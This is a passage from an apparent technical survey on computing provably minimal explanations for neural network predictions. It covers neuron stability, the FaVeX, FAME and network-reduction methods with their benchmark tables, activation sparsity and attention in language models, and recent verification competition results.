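
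None of these results uses the number of unstable neurons as its parameter. The closest is Sälzer and Lange's verification result, whose parameter is the total number of ReLU neurons and which covers a single query. The bound of n(m − 1)2<sup>U</sup> linear programs extends that idea to minimal explanations and makes finding one fixed-parameter tractable in U. For this to hold, U must be the number of neurons that a polynomial-time bounding method does not certify as stable on the largest region. If U counted only the truly unstable neurons, the algorithm would first have to identify them, which is NP-hard.

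## What explanation experiments show as networks grow

Minimal explanations are tractable in theory if few neurons are unstable on the largest region that a query covers. Testing this would require counting the unstable neurons in every query of an explanation, on networks of increasing size, but experiments mostly report how many features the explanation contains and how long it took to compute. The evidence about stability is therefore indirect. It comes from how each method works, how the networks were trained, and which parts of the method made it faster.

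### From 20 neurons to 230,000

Early exact methods, including that of Ignatiev and colleagues, translated the whole network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, this worked for networks with a few tens of ReLU neurons. Their own algorithm can send its queries to any robustness tool that meets a few conditions, so advances in verification also speed up explanation.

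Min Wu and colleagues' VeriX (2023) and its successor VeriX+ (2024) answer such queries for images. VeriX tests pixels one at a time with the deletion algorithm, and VeriX+ uses fewer queries by testing them in batches. Both use exact solvers such as Marabou, which *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes as limited to CPUs and unable to scale to large networks. De Palma and colleagues put the limit for provably minimal explanations at 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. On larger networks these methods still return sufficient sets, but some features may be unnecessary.

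De Palma and colleagues tested their own algorithm, FaVeX, on four networks of very different sizes:

| Network | ReLU neurons | Training | ε on MNIST | Time per MNIST image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2, fully connected | 20 | ordinary, with ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty | 0.1 | 21 s |
| FC-50x2, fully connected | 100 | ordinary, with ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty | 0.2 | 48 s |
| CNN-3, convolutional | about 24,600 | certified | 0.25 | 613 s |
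| CNN-7, convolutional | about 230,000 | certified | 0.25 | 4,447 s |

The time grows about 210-fold while the number of neurons grows 11,500-fold, but the times aren't directly comparable because the radius changes from row to row and the last two times are for a looser definition of explanation. Time limits also hide part of the growth. On the convolutional networks, the verifier spends at most 60 seconds on each query, so 784 single-pixel queries can't take more than about 13 hours. Harder queries instead leave more features undecided.

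### What carries over from one query to the next

FaVeX combines three ways to save work:

- **Batches first, then single features.** The algorithm tries to free all features at once and halves the batch whenever the proof fails. Once a batch of one fails, it tests the remaining features one by one.
- **Reused case splits.** The verifier saves the case distinctions from one query and starts the next query from them.
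- **Restricted counterexample search.** Like the method of Bassan and Katz, the algorithm varies only the newly freed features. It starts from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous search, even if that input was not a counterexample.

In one example from the tumour classifier, the verifier answers a query by splitting on one neuron and then, in the inactive branch, on another, which gives three cases. Every possible input falls into one of these cases, so the division remains valid when the next query frees another feature. Reusing it saves time if the same neurons are worth splitting on in both queries.

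De Palma and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The table gives the average time per image in seconds, measured on 100 images for FC-50x2, 10 for CNN-3 and only 3 for CNN-7. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

| Network, dataset, ε | One by one | Binary search | With reused splits | With restricted search too | Full FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-50x2, GTSRB, 0.1 | 688 | 477 | 275 | 55 | 30 |
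| FC-50x2, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 468 | 198 | 111 | 25 | 14 |
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | 1,165 | 1,027 | 1,041 | 728 | 613 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,374 | 1,334 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | 7,980 | 9,165 | 9,116 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,231 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

Reusing case splits cut the time by more than 40 per cent on the network with 100 neurons but made almost no difference on the larger ones. De Palma and colleagues suggest that in larger networks, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next. On CNN-3 with MNIST, removing the limit on the number of saved splits even raised the average time from 613 to 786 seconds.

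This result matters for the fourth premise, that explanation inherits the saving from stable neurons. Reused splits are the only part of FaVeX that carries information about phases from one query to the next, and they stop helping as networks grow. The verifier still skips the stable neurons within each query, but it has to choose again which of the other neurons to split on.

The restricted search helped most on FC-50x2, where it made the computation four to five times as fast. A counterexample ends a query immediately, without a proof that covers every phase, so this speedup doesn't depend on stability. On CNN-7 the restricted search helped with MNIST but not with CIFAR-10, where the full algorithm was only 5 per cent faster than testing features one by one.

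The order in which an algorithm tries the features also affects the size of the explanation. For each feature, FaVeX bounds the margin when only that feature varies, and it starts with the features that leave the largest margin. On GTSRB with FC-10x2, this order gave explanations of 352 features on average, compared with 737 for the order VeriX uses.

FaVeX can also pass a subproblem to a mixed-integer solver when the number of unsettled neurons falls below a chosen threshold. This would benefit directly from having few unstable neurons, but De Palma and colleagues used it only at two extreme settings. On the smallest networks, they called the solver before any case split. On harder ones, they called it only when no unsettled neurons were left, because it solved the remaining linear program faster than their usual bounding method.

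### Features the verifier cannot decide

On the convolutional networks, the choice of definition made more difference than the choice of algorithm. De Palma and colleagues used FaVeX to compute both standard explanations, which keep undecided features fixed, and the verifier-optimal ones from the previous section, which let them vary:

| Network, dataset | Definition | Features with a counterexample | Undecided features | Time per image (s) |
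|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | standard | 0 | 247.8 | 2,690 |
| CNN-3, MNIST | verifier-optimal | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | standard | 0 | 461.0 | 8,984 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | standard | 0 | 452.0 | 14,318 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | verifier-optimal | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | standard | 0 | 730.7 | 25,487 |
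| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 |

On CNN-7, standard explanations of CIFAR-10 images took about seven hours each and contained 731 features on average. These explanations are sufficient, but the verifier found no counterexample for any of their features, so all of the features might be unnecessary. Verifier-optimal explanations took less than two hours each, and the verifier found counterexamples for 467 features on average. The CNN-7 results cover only three images per dataset, so these averages could change a lot with a larger sample.

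The speed-up comes from letting the undecided features vary too, which gives an attack more ways to change the prediction, so it often finds a counterexample before the time runs out. Proofs become rare after the first undecided feature. Every later query also lets that feature vary, so proving one would also settle the earlier query that the verifier failed to resolve. From then on, the algorithm mainly searches for counterexamples, whereas stable neurons save the most work in proofs.

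Under the new definition, a counterexample is also weaker evidence that a feature is necessary. In a standard explanation, it shows that a feature can't be freed together with the features already proved safe. In a verifier-optimal explanation, it may also depend on changes to undecided features, as it does for the eighth feature of the tumour classifier. The 467 features have therefore not all been proven necessary.

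The explanations also remain large. The average verifier-optimal explanation covers about 72 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image when each of the 1,024 pixels counts as one feature. For MNIST on CNN-7, it covers 58 per cent, or 26 per cent counting only the pixels with a counterexample.

### Why the last queries are hard

CNN-3 and CNN-7 should be good candidates for explanation because they had certified training, which produced some of the highest shares of stable neurons in earlier experiments. But they were trained at a radius of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and De Palma and colleagues explained CNN-7 at larger radii, 0.25 and 16/255. In an LP-trained network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the number of unstable neurons jumped as soon as the radius exceeded the training radius. CNN-7 may therefore lose much of its stability at the radius used for the CIFAR-10 explanations, which is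 eight times the training radius.

Fixed pixels offset some of this loss, because a first-layer neuron's range depends only on the free pixels. At the end of a standard CIFAR-10 explanation on CNN-7, about 29 per cent of the pixels are free and the radius is eight times the training radius, so the average first-layer range is roughly 2.3 times as wide as during training. On MNIST, about 42 per cent of the pixels are free and the radius is only 1.25 times the training radius, so the average range is about half as wide as during training.

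Most first-layer neurons that training stabilised on MNIST should therefore still be stable. Yet the verifier could not decide any of the 452 remaining features. Deeper neurons may have become unstable, but the way the deletion algorithm works suggests another cause.

The algorithm enlarges the region for as long as the prediction provably holds, which pushes the decision margin towards zero. Later queries therefore cover regions where the prediction either barely holds or barely fails. When the prediction barely holds, even a small relaxation error forces case splits, and when it barely fails, counterexamples are rare and hard to find. Ordinary robustness queries, by contrast, include many images with large margins, which a verifier can settle without splitting.

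This would explain why the standard definition produced no counterexamples on the convolutional networks while the verifier-optimal one produced hundreds. Letting the undecided features vary moves the query well past the point where the prediction fails. It would also mean that computing an explanation takes more case splits than verifying robustness, even when the same neurons are unstable.

### Freeing features in batches

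The method in *FAME* avoids case splits, at least in its first phase. The running totals from the previous section give an exact answer when every neuron is stable. Boumazouza and colleagues extend them to networks with unstable neurons by replacing the exact margin with a linear bound from CROWN.

For each rival class i, CROWN provides a linear lower bound on the predicted class's lead. Let B<sub>i</sub> be the value of this bound at the original input, and let c<sub>ij</sub> be the most that freeing feature j can lower it. All features in a set A can be free together if, for every rival class i,

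Σ<sub>j∈A</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> ≤ B<sub>i</sub>.

If all neurons are certified stable, the bound equals the true margin and this test is exact, apart from ties. Each unstable neuron can add relaxation error, which makes it harder to free features and can leave the explanation further from minimal.

Finding the largest set that passes the test is NP-hard with more than two classes, so FAME usually chooses features greedily. Suppose the budgets B<sub>i</sub> for two rival classes are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The algorithm expresses each cost as a share of its budget and picks the feature whose larger share is smallest, which is the third feature, at 0.3. It picks the first feature next, bringing the totals to 5 and 11. The second feature no longer fits, because it would raise the first total to 12. On the four small networks tested, a single greedy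 pass ran 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver and left fewer than nine extra features in the explanation on average.

The linear bounds must hold for every value the free features can take. If all features can vary, the bounds can become so loose that even an empty set of freed features fails the test. FAME therefore computes the bounds for inputs in which at most m features change, without fixing in advance which ones. After freeing a batch, it recomputes the bounds, letting the freed features and at most m others vary, and looks for another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually with CROWN.

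The result is sufficient for the original network but minimal only relative to CROWN, meaning that CROWN's bounds can't show that any further single feature may be freed. An optional second phase uses attacks to confirm necessary features and then runs VeriX+ to obtain a truly minimal explanation. The table compares the average number of features and the time in seconds:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, first phase | FAME with VeriX+ |
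|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 / 13.9 | 225.1 / 8.8 | 224.4 / 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 / 56.7 | 122.1 / 5.6 | 113.5 / 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 / 56.2 | 332.7 / 5.3 | 332.7 / 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 / 185.0 | 322.4 / 7.4 | 322.4 / 138.1 |

In three of the four cases, the first phase gave a smaller explanation than VeriX+ alone, even though it doesn't guarantee minimality. This is possible because one input can have minimal explanations of very different sizes. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the exact phase added about 131 seconds without shrinking the average explanation. Nearly all of the time went into proving that the explanation was minimal.

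Boumazouza and colleagues describe these networks as medium- to large-scale, but the architectures they list have only 20 ReLU neurons each. The inputs are full-sized images, so the results show that the method can handle many features, but they are little evidence about networks with many neurons, since VeriX could already prove minimality at this size. The averages also exclude images whose prediction is robust at the chosen radius, because their explanations are empty.

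ResNet-2B, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, is the better test of scale. Judging by its layer sizes, it has a few thousand ReLU neurons. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. At ε = 2/255, a single pass of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated passes freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a GPU. The gain suggests that restricting the region made the bounds much tighter. More neurons may have become stable, or the relaxations of the unstable ones may have improved, but the published figures don't separate these effects.

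The final result for ResNet-2B is also unclear. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the full first phase, including the individual tests, freed only 241 pixels on average. Those tests can only add to the freed set, so the two averages may cover different images. The explanation contains about 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which figure is right, and neither set is proven minimal.

### Explaining a smaller network

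FAME uses faster but less exact tests, whereas *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) makes each query smaller. Its method computes the interval of outputs each neuron can produce in the region. It then removes some neurons and adds their intervals, multiplied by their outgoing weights, to the biases of the next layer. The smaller network produces a range of scores for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class wins even in the worst case, this proves that it also wins in the original network.

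If the proof fails, the method looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature must stay fixed. If it doesn't, the reduced network was too coarse, so the method restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 per cent at each step.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of four features and five hidden neurons. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), each free feature can move by 0.1, and the prediction is positive if the output is above 0. Two of the neurons always output zero in this region. The other three compute p = 0.1x<sub>1</sub>, q = 0.2x<sub>2</sub> and r = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> − 1.3x<sub>4</sub>, and the output is r − 5p − 5q. The method frees the features in order:

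- **x<sub>1</sub> free.** Keeping only r is enough. Its minimum is 1.6, and the removed neurons contribute at least −1.55, so the output is at least 0.05.
- **x<sub>2</sub> free too.** The same reduced network gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.65 = −0.15, which proves nothing. Restoring q lets x<sub>2</sub> cancel and raises the bound to 0.05.
- **x<sub>3</sub> free too.** The bound falls to −0.05, so the method has to restore the full network, which gives 0.05.
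- **x<sub>4</sub> free too.** The output can now fall to −0.08, so x<sub>4</sub> stays fixed and forms the explanation.

All five neurons are stable throughout this example, so the output simplifies to 0.5x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> − 1.3x<sub>4</sub>, with a margin of 0.2 at the input. Freeing the four features in order lowers the margin by at most 0.05, 0, 0.1 and 0.13. The first three can be freed together because their total is 0.15, but adding the fourth would raise it to 0.28, which exceeds the margin. The running totals for stable neurons would have given the same explanation without building a reduced network.

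The method benefits from neurons with narrow output intervals, whether or not their phases are stable. Removing a stably inactive neuron causes no error, but a stably active neuron can have a wide range of outputs, so removing it can cause a large error. Removing an unstable neuron whose pre-activation stays between −0.01 and 0.01 causes almost no error.

Two of the three networks in the experiments have no ReLU phases at all. They use sigmoid neurons, which respond smoothly and level off near 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 network uses ReLU and, by its listed layer sizes, has more than 30,000 neurons. Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the deletion algorithm on the full network, using the verifier CORA for both:

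| Dataset, activation, ε | Time, full network (s) | Time, reduced networks (s) | Time limit (s) | Features at limit, full | Features at limit, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid, 0.01 | 208 | 122 | 100 | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB, sigmoid, 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502.4 | 230.6 |

Unlike FAME's first phase, this method can guarantee a minimal explanation. Bassan and colleagues prove that it returns the same one as the deletion algorithm if every query on the full network ends in a proof or a real counterexample. If a user stops it early, the explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

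The CIFAR-10 experiment used a radius of 0.001 because the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so the region contains no other image that such a file could store. A radius this small should keep many more neurons stable than the 2/255 common in robustness tests, but it makes the explanation nearly useless as a statement about other images.

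The same experiments give a reason to accept such long running times. Anchors and SIS, which choose features by sampling, are meant to find nearly sufficient sets. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25 per cent of its explanations on MNIST and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 were sufficient within the radius. For SIS, the figures were 22 and 0 per cent.

### Stability, better search or weaker definitions

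Most of the measured speedups come from sources other than neuron stability. On small networks, FaVeX became faster mainly by finding counterexamples sooner. On the two convolutional networks, changing the definition of an explanation made FaVeX 3.2 to 7.8 times as fast. Under the new definition, its other improvements made it only 1.05 to 1.9 times as fast as testing features one by one. FAME saves time by accepting explanations that are minimal only relative to CROWN, and Bassan and colleagues made explanation 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast by removing neurons with narrow output ranges.

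Stability probably still contributes. FaVeX's verifier splits only on neurons that its bounds don't prove stable, and without certified training it might not have been able to handle CNN-7 at all. But neither De Palma and colleagues nor Boumazouza and colleagues report how many neurons were unstable in any query, and none of these experiments varied stability alone. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the saving in robustness verification carries over to explanation.

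FaVeX's verifier already computes bounds on every pre-activation at the start of each query, so counting the unstable neurons would only require recording how many of these intervals cross zero. A stronger test would compare explanations for two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy, only one of them trained for stability. De Palma and colleagues list the effect of training methods on formal explanation as future work.

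## Whether stability survives in large models

The largest network in these explanation experiments has about 230,000 ReLU neurons and classifies small images. Many people want explanations of language models' answers, but those models are far larger and have a different structure. Counting the stable neurons in a language model would be the most direct test of the fifth premise, that all of this still holds in large models. Researchers have mostly measured activation sparsity instead, which is the share of neurons that output zero on a single input.

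### Sparsity in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Most current models are transformers, which alternate between attention and feed-forward blocks. Attention combines information from different tokens. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, in much the same way as the hidden layers in earlier sections process an input.

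Researchers first became interested in sparsity because it could make models faster. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *BitSparse* that the "lazy neuron" study of 2023 documented sparse ReLU activations emerging in trained transformers. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2024) then used the zero activations to make language models faster, since a program doesn't need to load weights that it would only multiply by zero.

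Zhu and colleagues save memory during training by storing only the nonzero activations. They measured two models with squared ReLU, which outputs 0 for a negative pre-activation z and z<sup>2</sup> for a positive one. In Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters, an average of 92.73 per cent of feed-forward activations were zero. The lowest average in any of 256 batches of text was 91.76 per cent. In a transformer with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training, although nothing in the training objective rewards zeros. Random starting weights make positive and negative pre-activations about equally likely, which would explain the initial 50 per cent.

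These two models differ in architecture as well as size, so comparing them can't show whether size causes sparsity. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares models of different sizes within the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Activations in these models are rarely exactly zero, so Szatkowski and colleagues set the smaller ones to zero. They keep the largest activations until these make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute value. If the activations are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 80 per cent, they keep the 5 and the 3, which gives a sparsity of 50 per cent.

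They then looked for the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy, averaged over nine tasks. This "critical sparsity" tended to increase with model size, though it varied widely between tasks. Larger models evidently have more activations that can be removed with little loss of accuracy. But removing them can still change individual answers, as with the approximate pruning of Xiao and colleagues, so a high critical sparsity does not prove stability.

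### From sparsity to stability

A verifier can ignore the neurons that are off only if the same ones stay off throughout the region, so having 93 per cent of the neurons off at a given input does not mean that about 93 per cent are stable.

In large models, the set of active neurons changes from one piece of text to another. Zhu and colleagues note that different tokens activate different neurons, which is why methods that skip the weights of inactive neurons do not carry over to training, where many tokens pass through the model together. If each neuron were active on a random 7.27 per cent of tokens, only about one in 1,900 would stay off for 100 tokens in a row. Real neurons differ in how often they are active, so more of them would stay off. We can't work out how many from the average sparsity, even if it is steady from batch to batch, because the share of active neurons can stay the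 same while the neurons themselves change.

A small region around one input is a more favourable case for stability. Whether a neuron is stable there depends on how far its pre-activation is from zero and how much it can change within the region. Sparsity depends only on its sign at the input. For example, if a neuron has 4,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.02, and every input can change by up to 0.001, the pre-activation can change by up to 0.08. The neuron is stable if its pre-activation starts at −10 and unstable if it starts at −0.01, but it counts equally towards sparsity in both cases. A model with 93 per cent sparsity could therefore have very few stable neurons in such a region, while nearly all neurons could be stable in a model with 50 per cent sparsity.

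Squared ReLU weakens the argument further. A verifier can still remove a stably inactive neuron exactly, but a stably active one squares its pre-activation, so it remains nonlinear even when its phase is fixed. In the larger image classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues, most stable neurons were active. In a model with squared ReLU, only the inactive ones would simplify verification as much as they do with ordinary ReLU.

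### Measuring stability directly

A researcher could partly test stability just by running the model on a sentence, slightly perturbing its embeddings or replacing words with synonyms, and recording which neurons change phase. Like the dataset tests described earlier, this could prove that neurons are unstable but not that they are stable. If many neurons changed phase, that would still be enough to reject the premise.

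A related measurement exists for attention. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes how much weight one token gives to every other. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the token that receives the most weight stays the same for every perturbation of the embeddings within a radius ε. In GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, earlier work had identified two first-layer heads, 0.1 and 0.10, as detectors of repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the share for which the method could certify the top token was as follows:

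| Head | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

On the unperturbed sentences, head 0.10 showed the expected behaviour in all 60 cases and head 0.1 in 36. The two heads differ much more within the region. Some other heads were more stable, and one pair could be certified together for 54 of the 60 sentences even at 0.002. A failed certificate might reflect loose bounds rather than a real change in attention. Still, the experiment illustrates why testing individual inputs is a poor substitute for testing a region. It does not measure ReLU phases, so it does not show how many neurons are stable.

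### Activations without phases

Many current models have no ReLU phases at all. According to Szatkowski and colleagues, modern language models typically use gated feed-forward blocks, which compute

W<sub>d</sub>((W<sub>u</sub>x) ⊙ σ(W<sub>g</sub>x)).

Here x is the token's vector, the three W's are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ is usually SiLU or GELU. Both functions resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), so its output is about −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.03 at z = −5. As z falls further, the output approaches zero but never reaches it.

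Because SiLU is curved, no straight line matches it exactly on any interval. By *Clip-and-Verify*'s definition of stability, a SiLU neuron is therefore stable only if its pre-activation is constant. One could instead call a neuron "nearly stable" if its output stays close to zero. A verifier could replace such a neuron with a narrow interval, as Bassan and colleagues do when they shrink a network. The bounds would still be valid, but the errors from many thousands of these intervals can add up.

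Replacing SiLU with ReLU would restore the active and inactive phases, but Szatkowski and colleagues point out that this often requires more training and can make the model worse. Any proof would then cover only the new model. Even with ReLU, the block is simple only when the gate is inactive and sets the product to zero. When the gate is active, the block multiplies two quantities that both depend on x, which gives a quadratic function.

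### Attention and normalisation

Even if every feed-forward neuron were a stable ReLU, a transformer would not be affine, because attention and layer normalisation are not affine. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers in each vector and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps them on a similar scale.

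*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that these exponentials and divisions lie outside linear arithmetic, so a solver for linear constraints can't encode them exactly. The paper uses such a solver on a toy ReLU network but uses CROWN for a standard transformer. The true limit lies between the certified radius and the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, so the paper compares the two to see how loose CROWN's bounds are.

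If an attention head attends to two tokens with values 1 and 0, and their scores differ by t, its output is 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>). Unlike a ReLU, this function has no linear phases for a verifier to split on. The verifier can still divide the range of t into smaller pieces and bound the function more tightly on each, and with enough pieces it can decide any property that holds or fails by a clear margin. But the function isn't linear on any piece, however small, so the limit of 2<sup>k</sup> linear programs for k unstable neurons no longer applies.

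Better bounds can avoid some of this work. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that when each of an attention head's scores can vary within an interval, the largest possible output occurs with every score at either the top or the bottom of its interval. With 100 tokens, this leaves 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, but sorting the tokens by value reduces them to about 100 candidates. Suppose three tokens have values 3, 1 and 0, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Giving the first token the high score and the others the low one yields about 2.47, while giving the first two the high score yields 1.87, so the maximum is about 2.47.

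This is the tightest bound that the intervals alone allow. But it ignores how the scores are related to each other and to the values, all of which depend on the same tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the bound on attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the reported gains are for small image classifiers.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues show how much one such link can matter. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. If each interval is considered separately, the second token can tie with the first at 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first and third are at least 0.5 and 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3. It is therefore at least 0.2 below the first.

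### What one per cent leaves

Suppose we set these obstacles aside and consider a model with 500,000 ReLU neurons per token, 99 per cent of them stable. Each token position then has 5,000 unstable neurons, which give 5,000 possible splits and up to 2<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1,505</sup>, combinations of phases. A text of 100 tokens has 500,000 unstable neurons.

The highest share of stable neurons in the earlier counts was 99.4 per cent, in an MNIST classifier with certified training. At that share, the large model would still have about 3,200 unstable neurons per token. For it to have only 20 unstable neurons across 100 tokens, 99.99996 per cent of its neurons would have to be stable.

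As earlier sections showed, verifiers often finish after checking far fewer cases than the maximum. But each step takes longer in a large model. The network in *Clip-and-Verify*'s timing example has only 6,244 hidden neurons, yet recomputing all its bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Updating the existing linear bounds for a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds. The hypothetical language model has three to six times as many unstable neurons at a single token position, even though a much larger share of its neurons is stable.

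Memory is another limit, because standard implementations of CROWN and similar methods must hold the weights and relaxation coefficients on one accelerator (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Suppose a layer has 16,000 neurons at each of 100 positions, and the input is 100 embeddings of 4,000 numbers each. One linear lower bound for every neuron then requires 640 billion coefficients, or about 2.6 terabytes at four bytes each. A program can compute these in batches, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt methods from model training to spread the work over several accelerators, but neither approach reduces the number of unstable neurons.

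In many language models, the computation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. If only the last 10 of 100 tokens can vary, every neuron at the first 90 positions is therefore stable. If 1 per cent of the neurons at the other 10 positions are unstable, that leaves 50,000 unstable neurons instead of 500,000. An algorithm that computes explanations could therefore start by freeing the last tokens, but this advantage disappears once it frees a token near the beginning.

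### Regions of text

A small region around an image contains slightly altered images, but it is less clear what a small region around a text contains, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Verifiers usually perturb the embeddings instead. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the practical reason that if the region includes the embeddings of a word's synonyms, a proof covers every substitution of those synonyms.

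Current radii can be much too small to include a second text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate that their radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. A proof at these radii covers infinitely many embeddings, but the only text it covers is the original. Enlarging the region to include another text would make more neurons unstable and loosen the bounds on attention.

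Another option is to build the region from actual sentences. The safeNLP language benchmark, part of the annual verification competition, uses variants of each sentence made by changing characters and words and by paraphrasing with a language model. The region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. A proof for this box covers every one of those variants, but it doesn't necessarily cover other paraphrases, and a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

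For abductive explanation, the features could be words. If each free word has ten allowed values, five free words give 100,000 texts. A program can run the model on all of them and get an exact answer, whatever activation function the model uses and however many neurons change phase. Twenty free words give 10<sup>20</sup> texts, which is far too many to run. Stability would therefore be most useful when many words are free, but that is also when the texts differ most and neurons are least likely to keep their phases.

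### The present limit of exact verification

The 2026 competition shows what verifiers can handle. These are results for its winner, α,β-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues report them. A query counts as decided if the verifier found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit:

| Benchmark | Network | Region | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 128 ReLU neurons | box in 30 dimensions | 1,080 of 1,080 |
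| CIFAR-100 | residual, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | residual, 3.6 million parameters | small changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | convolutional, 138 million parameters | from one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | all pixels within 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

The result for VGG16, a well-known image classifier, is limited evidence that size is no obstacle, because a network's parameter count is different from its neuron count and the difficulty depends heavily on the query. Some of the 18 queries let only one pixel vary, which resembles the first step of the deletion algorithm, but the last steps of computing a short explanation would let nearly all pixels vary. The benchmark also allows six hours in total, or 20 minutes per query on average, whereas an explanation could require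 thousands of queries.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries undecided. They have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is an affine function after training because its statistics are then fixed. The designers also removed the queries that a simple CROWN-like method could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so the verifier's success rate on all images would be higher.

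Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but this is weak evidence that the problem is solved. Ladner and colleagues warn that a tool that wrongly claimed proofs would rarely be caught, because most of the false properties had been removed. ACT also returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. If its 200 proofs are valid, small vision transformers are easier to verify than α,β-CROWN's result suggests, but these networks are still tiny compared with a language model.

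The safeNLP result is also narrow, because the proofs cover only a classifier with one hidden layer. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into the embedding that the classifier takes as input. α,β-CROWN decided every query within 20 seconds, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. An explanation based on such a proof could identify coordinates of the embedding but not words of the sentence, because the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT.

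The competition also includes evidence on what happens when a convolutional network gets wider. One of its designers trained pairs of networks with the same certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset, ε | Accuracy, standard | Timeouts | Accuracy, wide | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 6.58% | 85.37% | 14.33% |
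| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 1.34% | 57.74% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 2.36% | 41.89% | 4.01% |

The wider network was more accurate at 2/255, but it had more than twice as many timeouts. Width made no difference at 8/255, where both networks were much less accurate. This fits the earlier evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and stability, but Ladner and colleagues do not report how many neurons were unstable, and smaller decision margins could also have caused the timeouts.

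### Guarantees for language models

Some guarantees exist for language models, but they are narrower or weaker than an exact proof about the model's output. Zhang, Huang and colleagues extended their attention certificates beyond the first layer of GPT-2. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified that the top token would not change in 41.1 per cent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Random sampling and attacks found no change in 90.9 per cent of cases, so the true share of stable cases could be more than twice the certified share.

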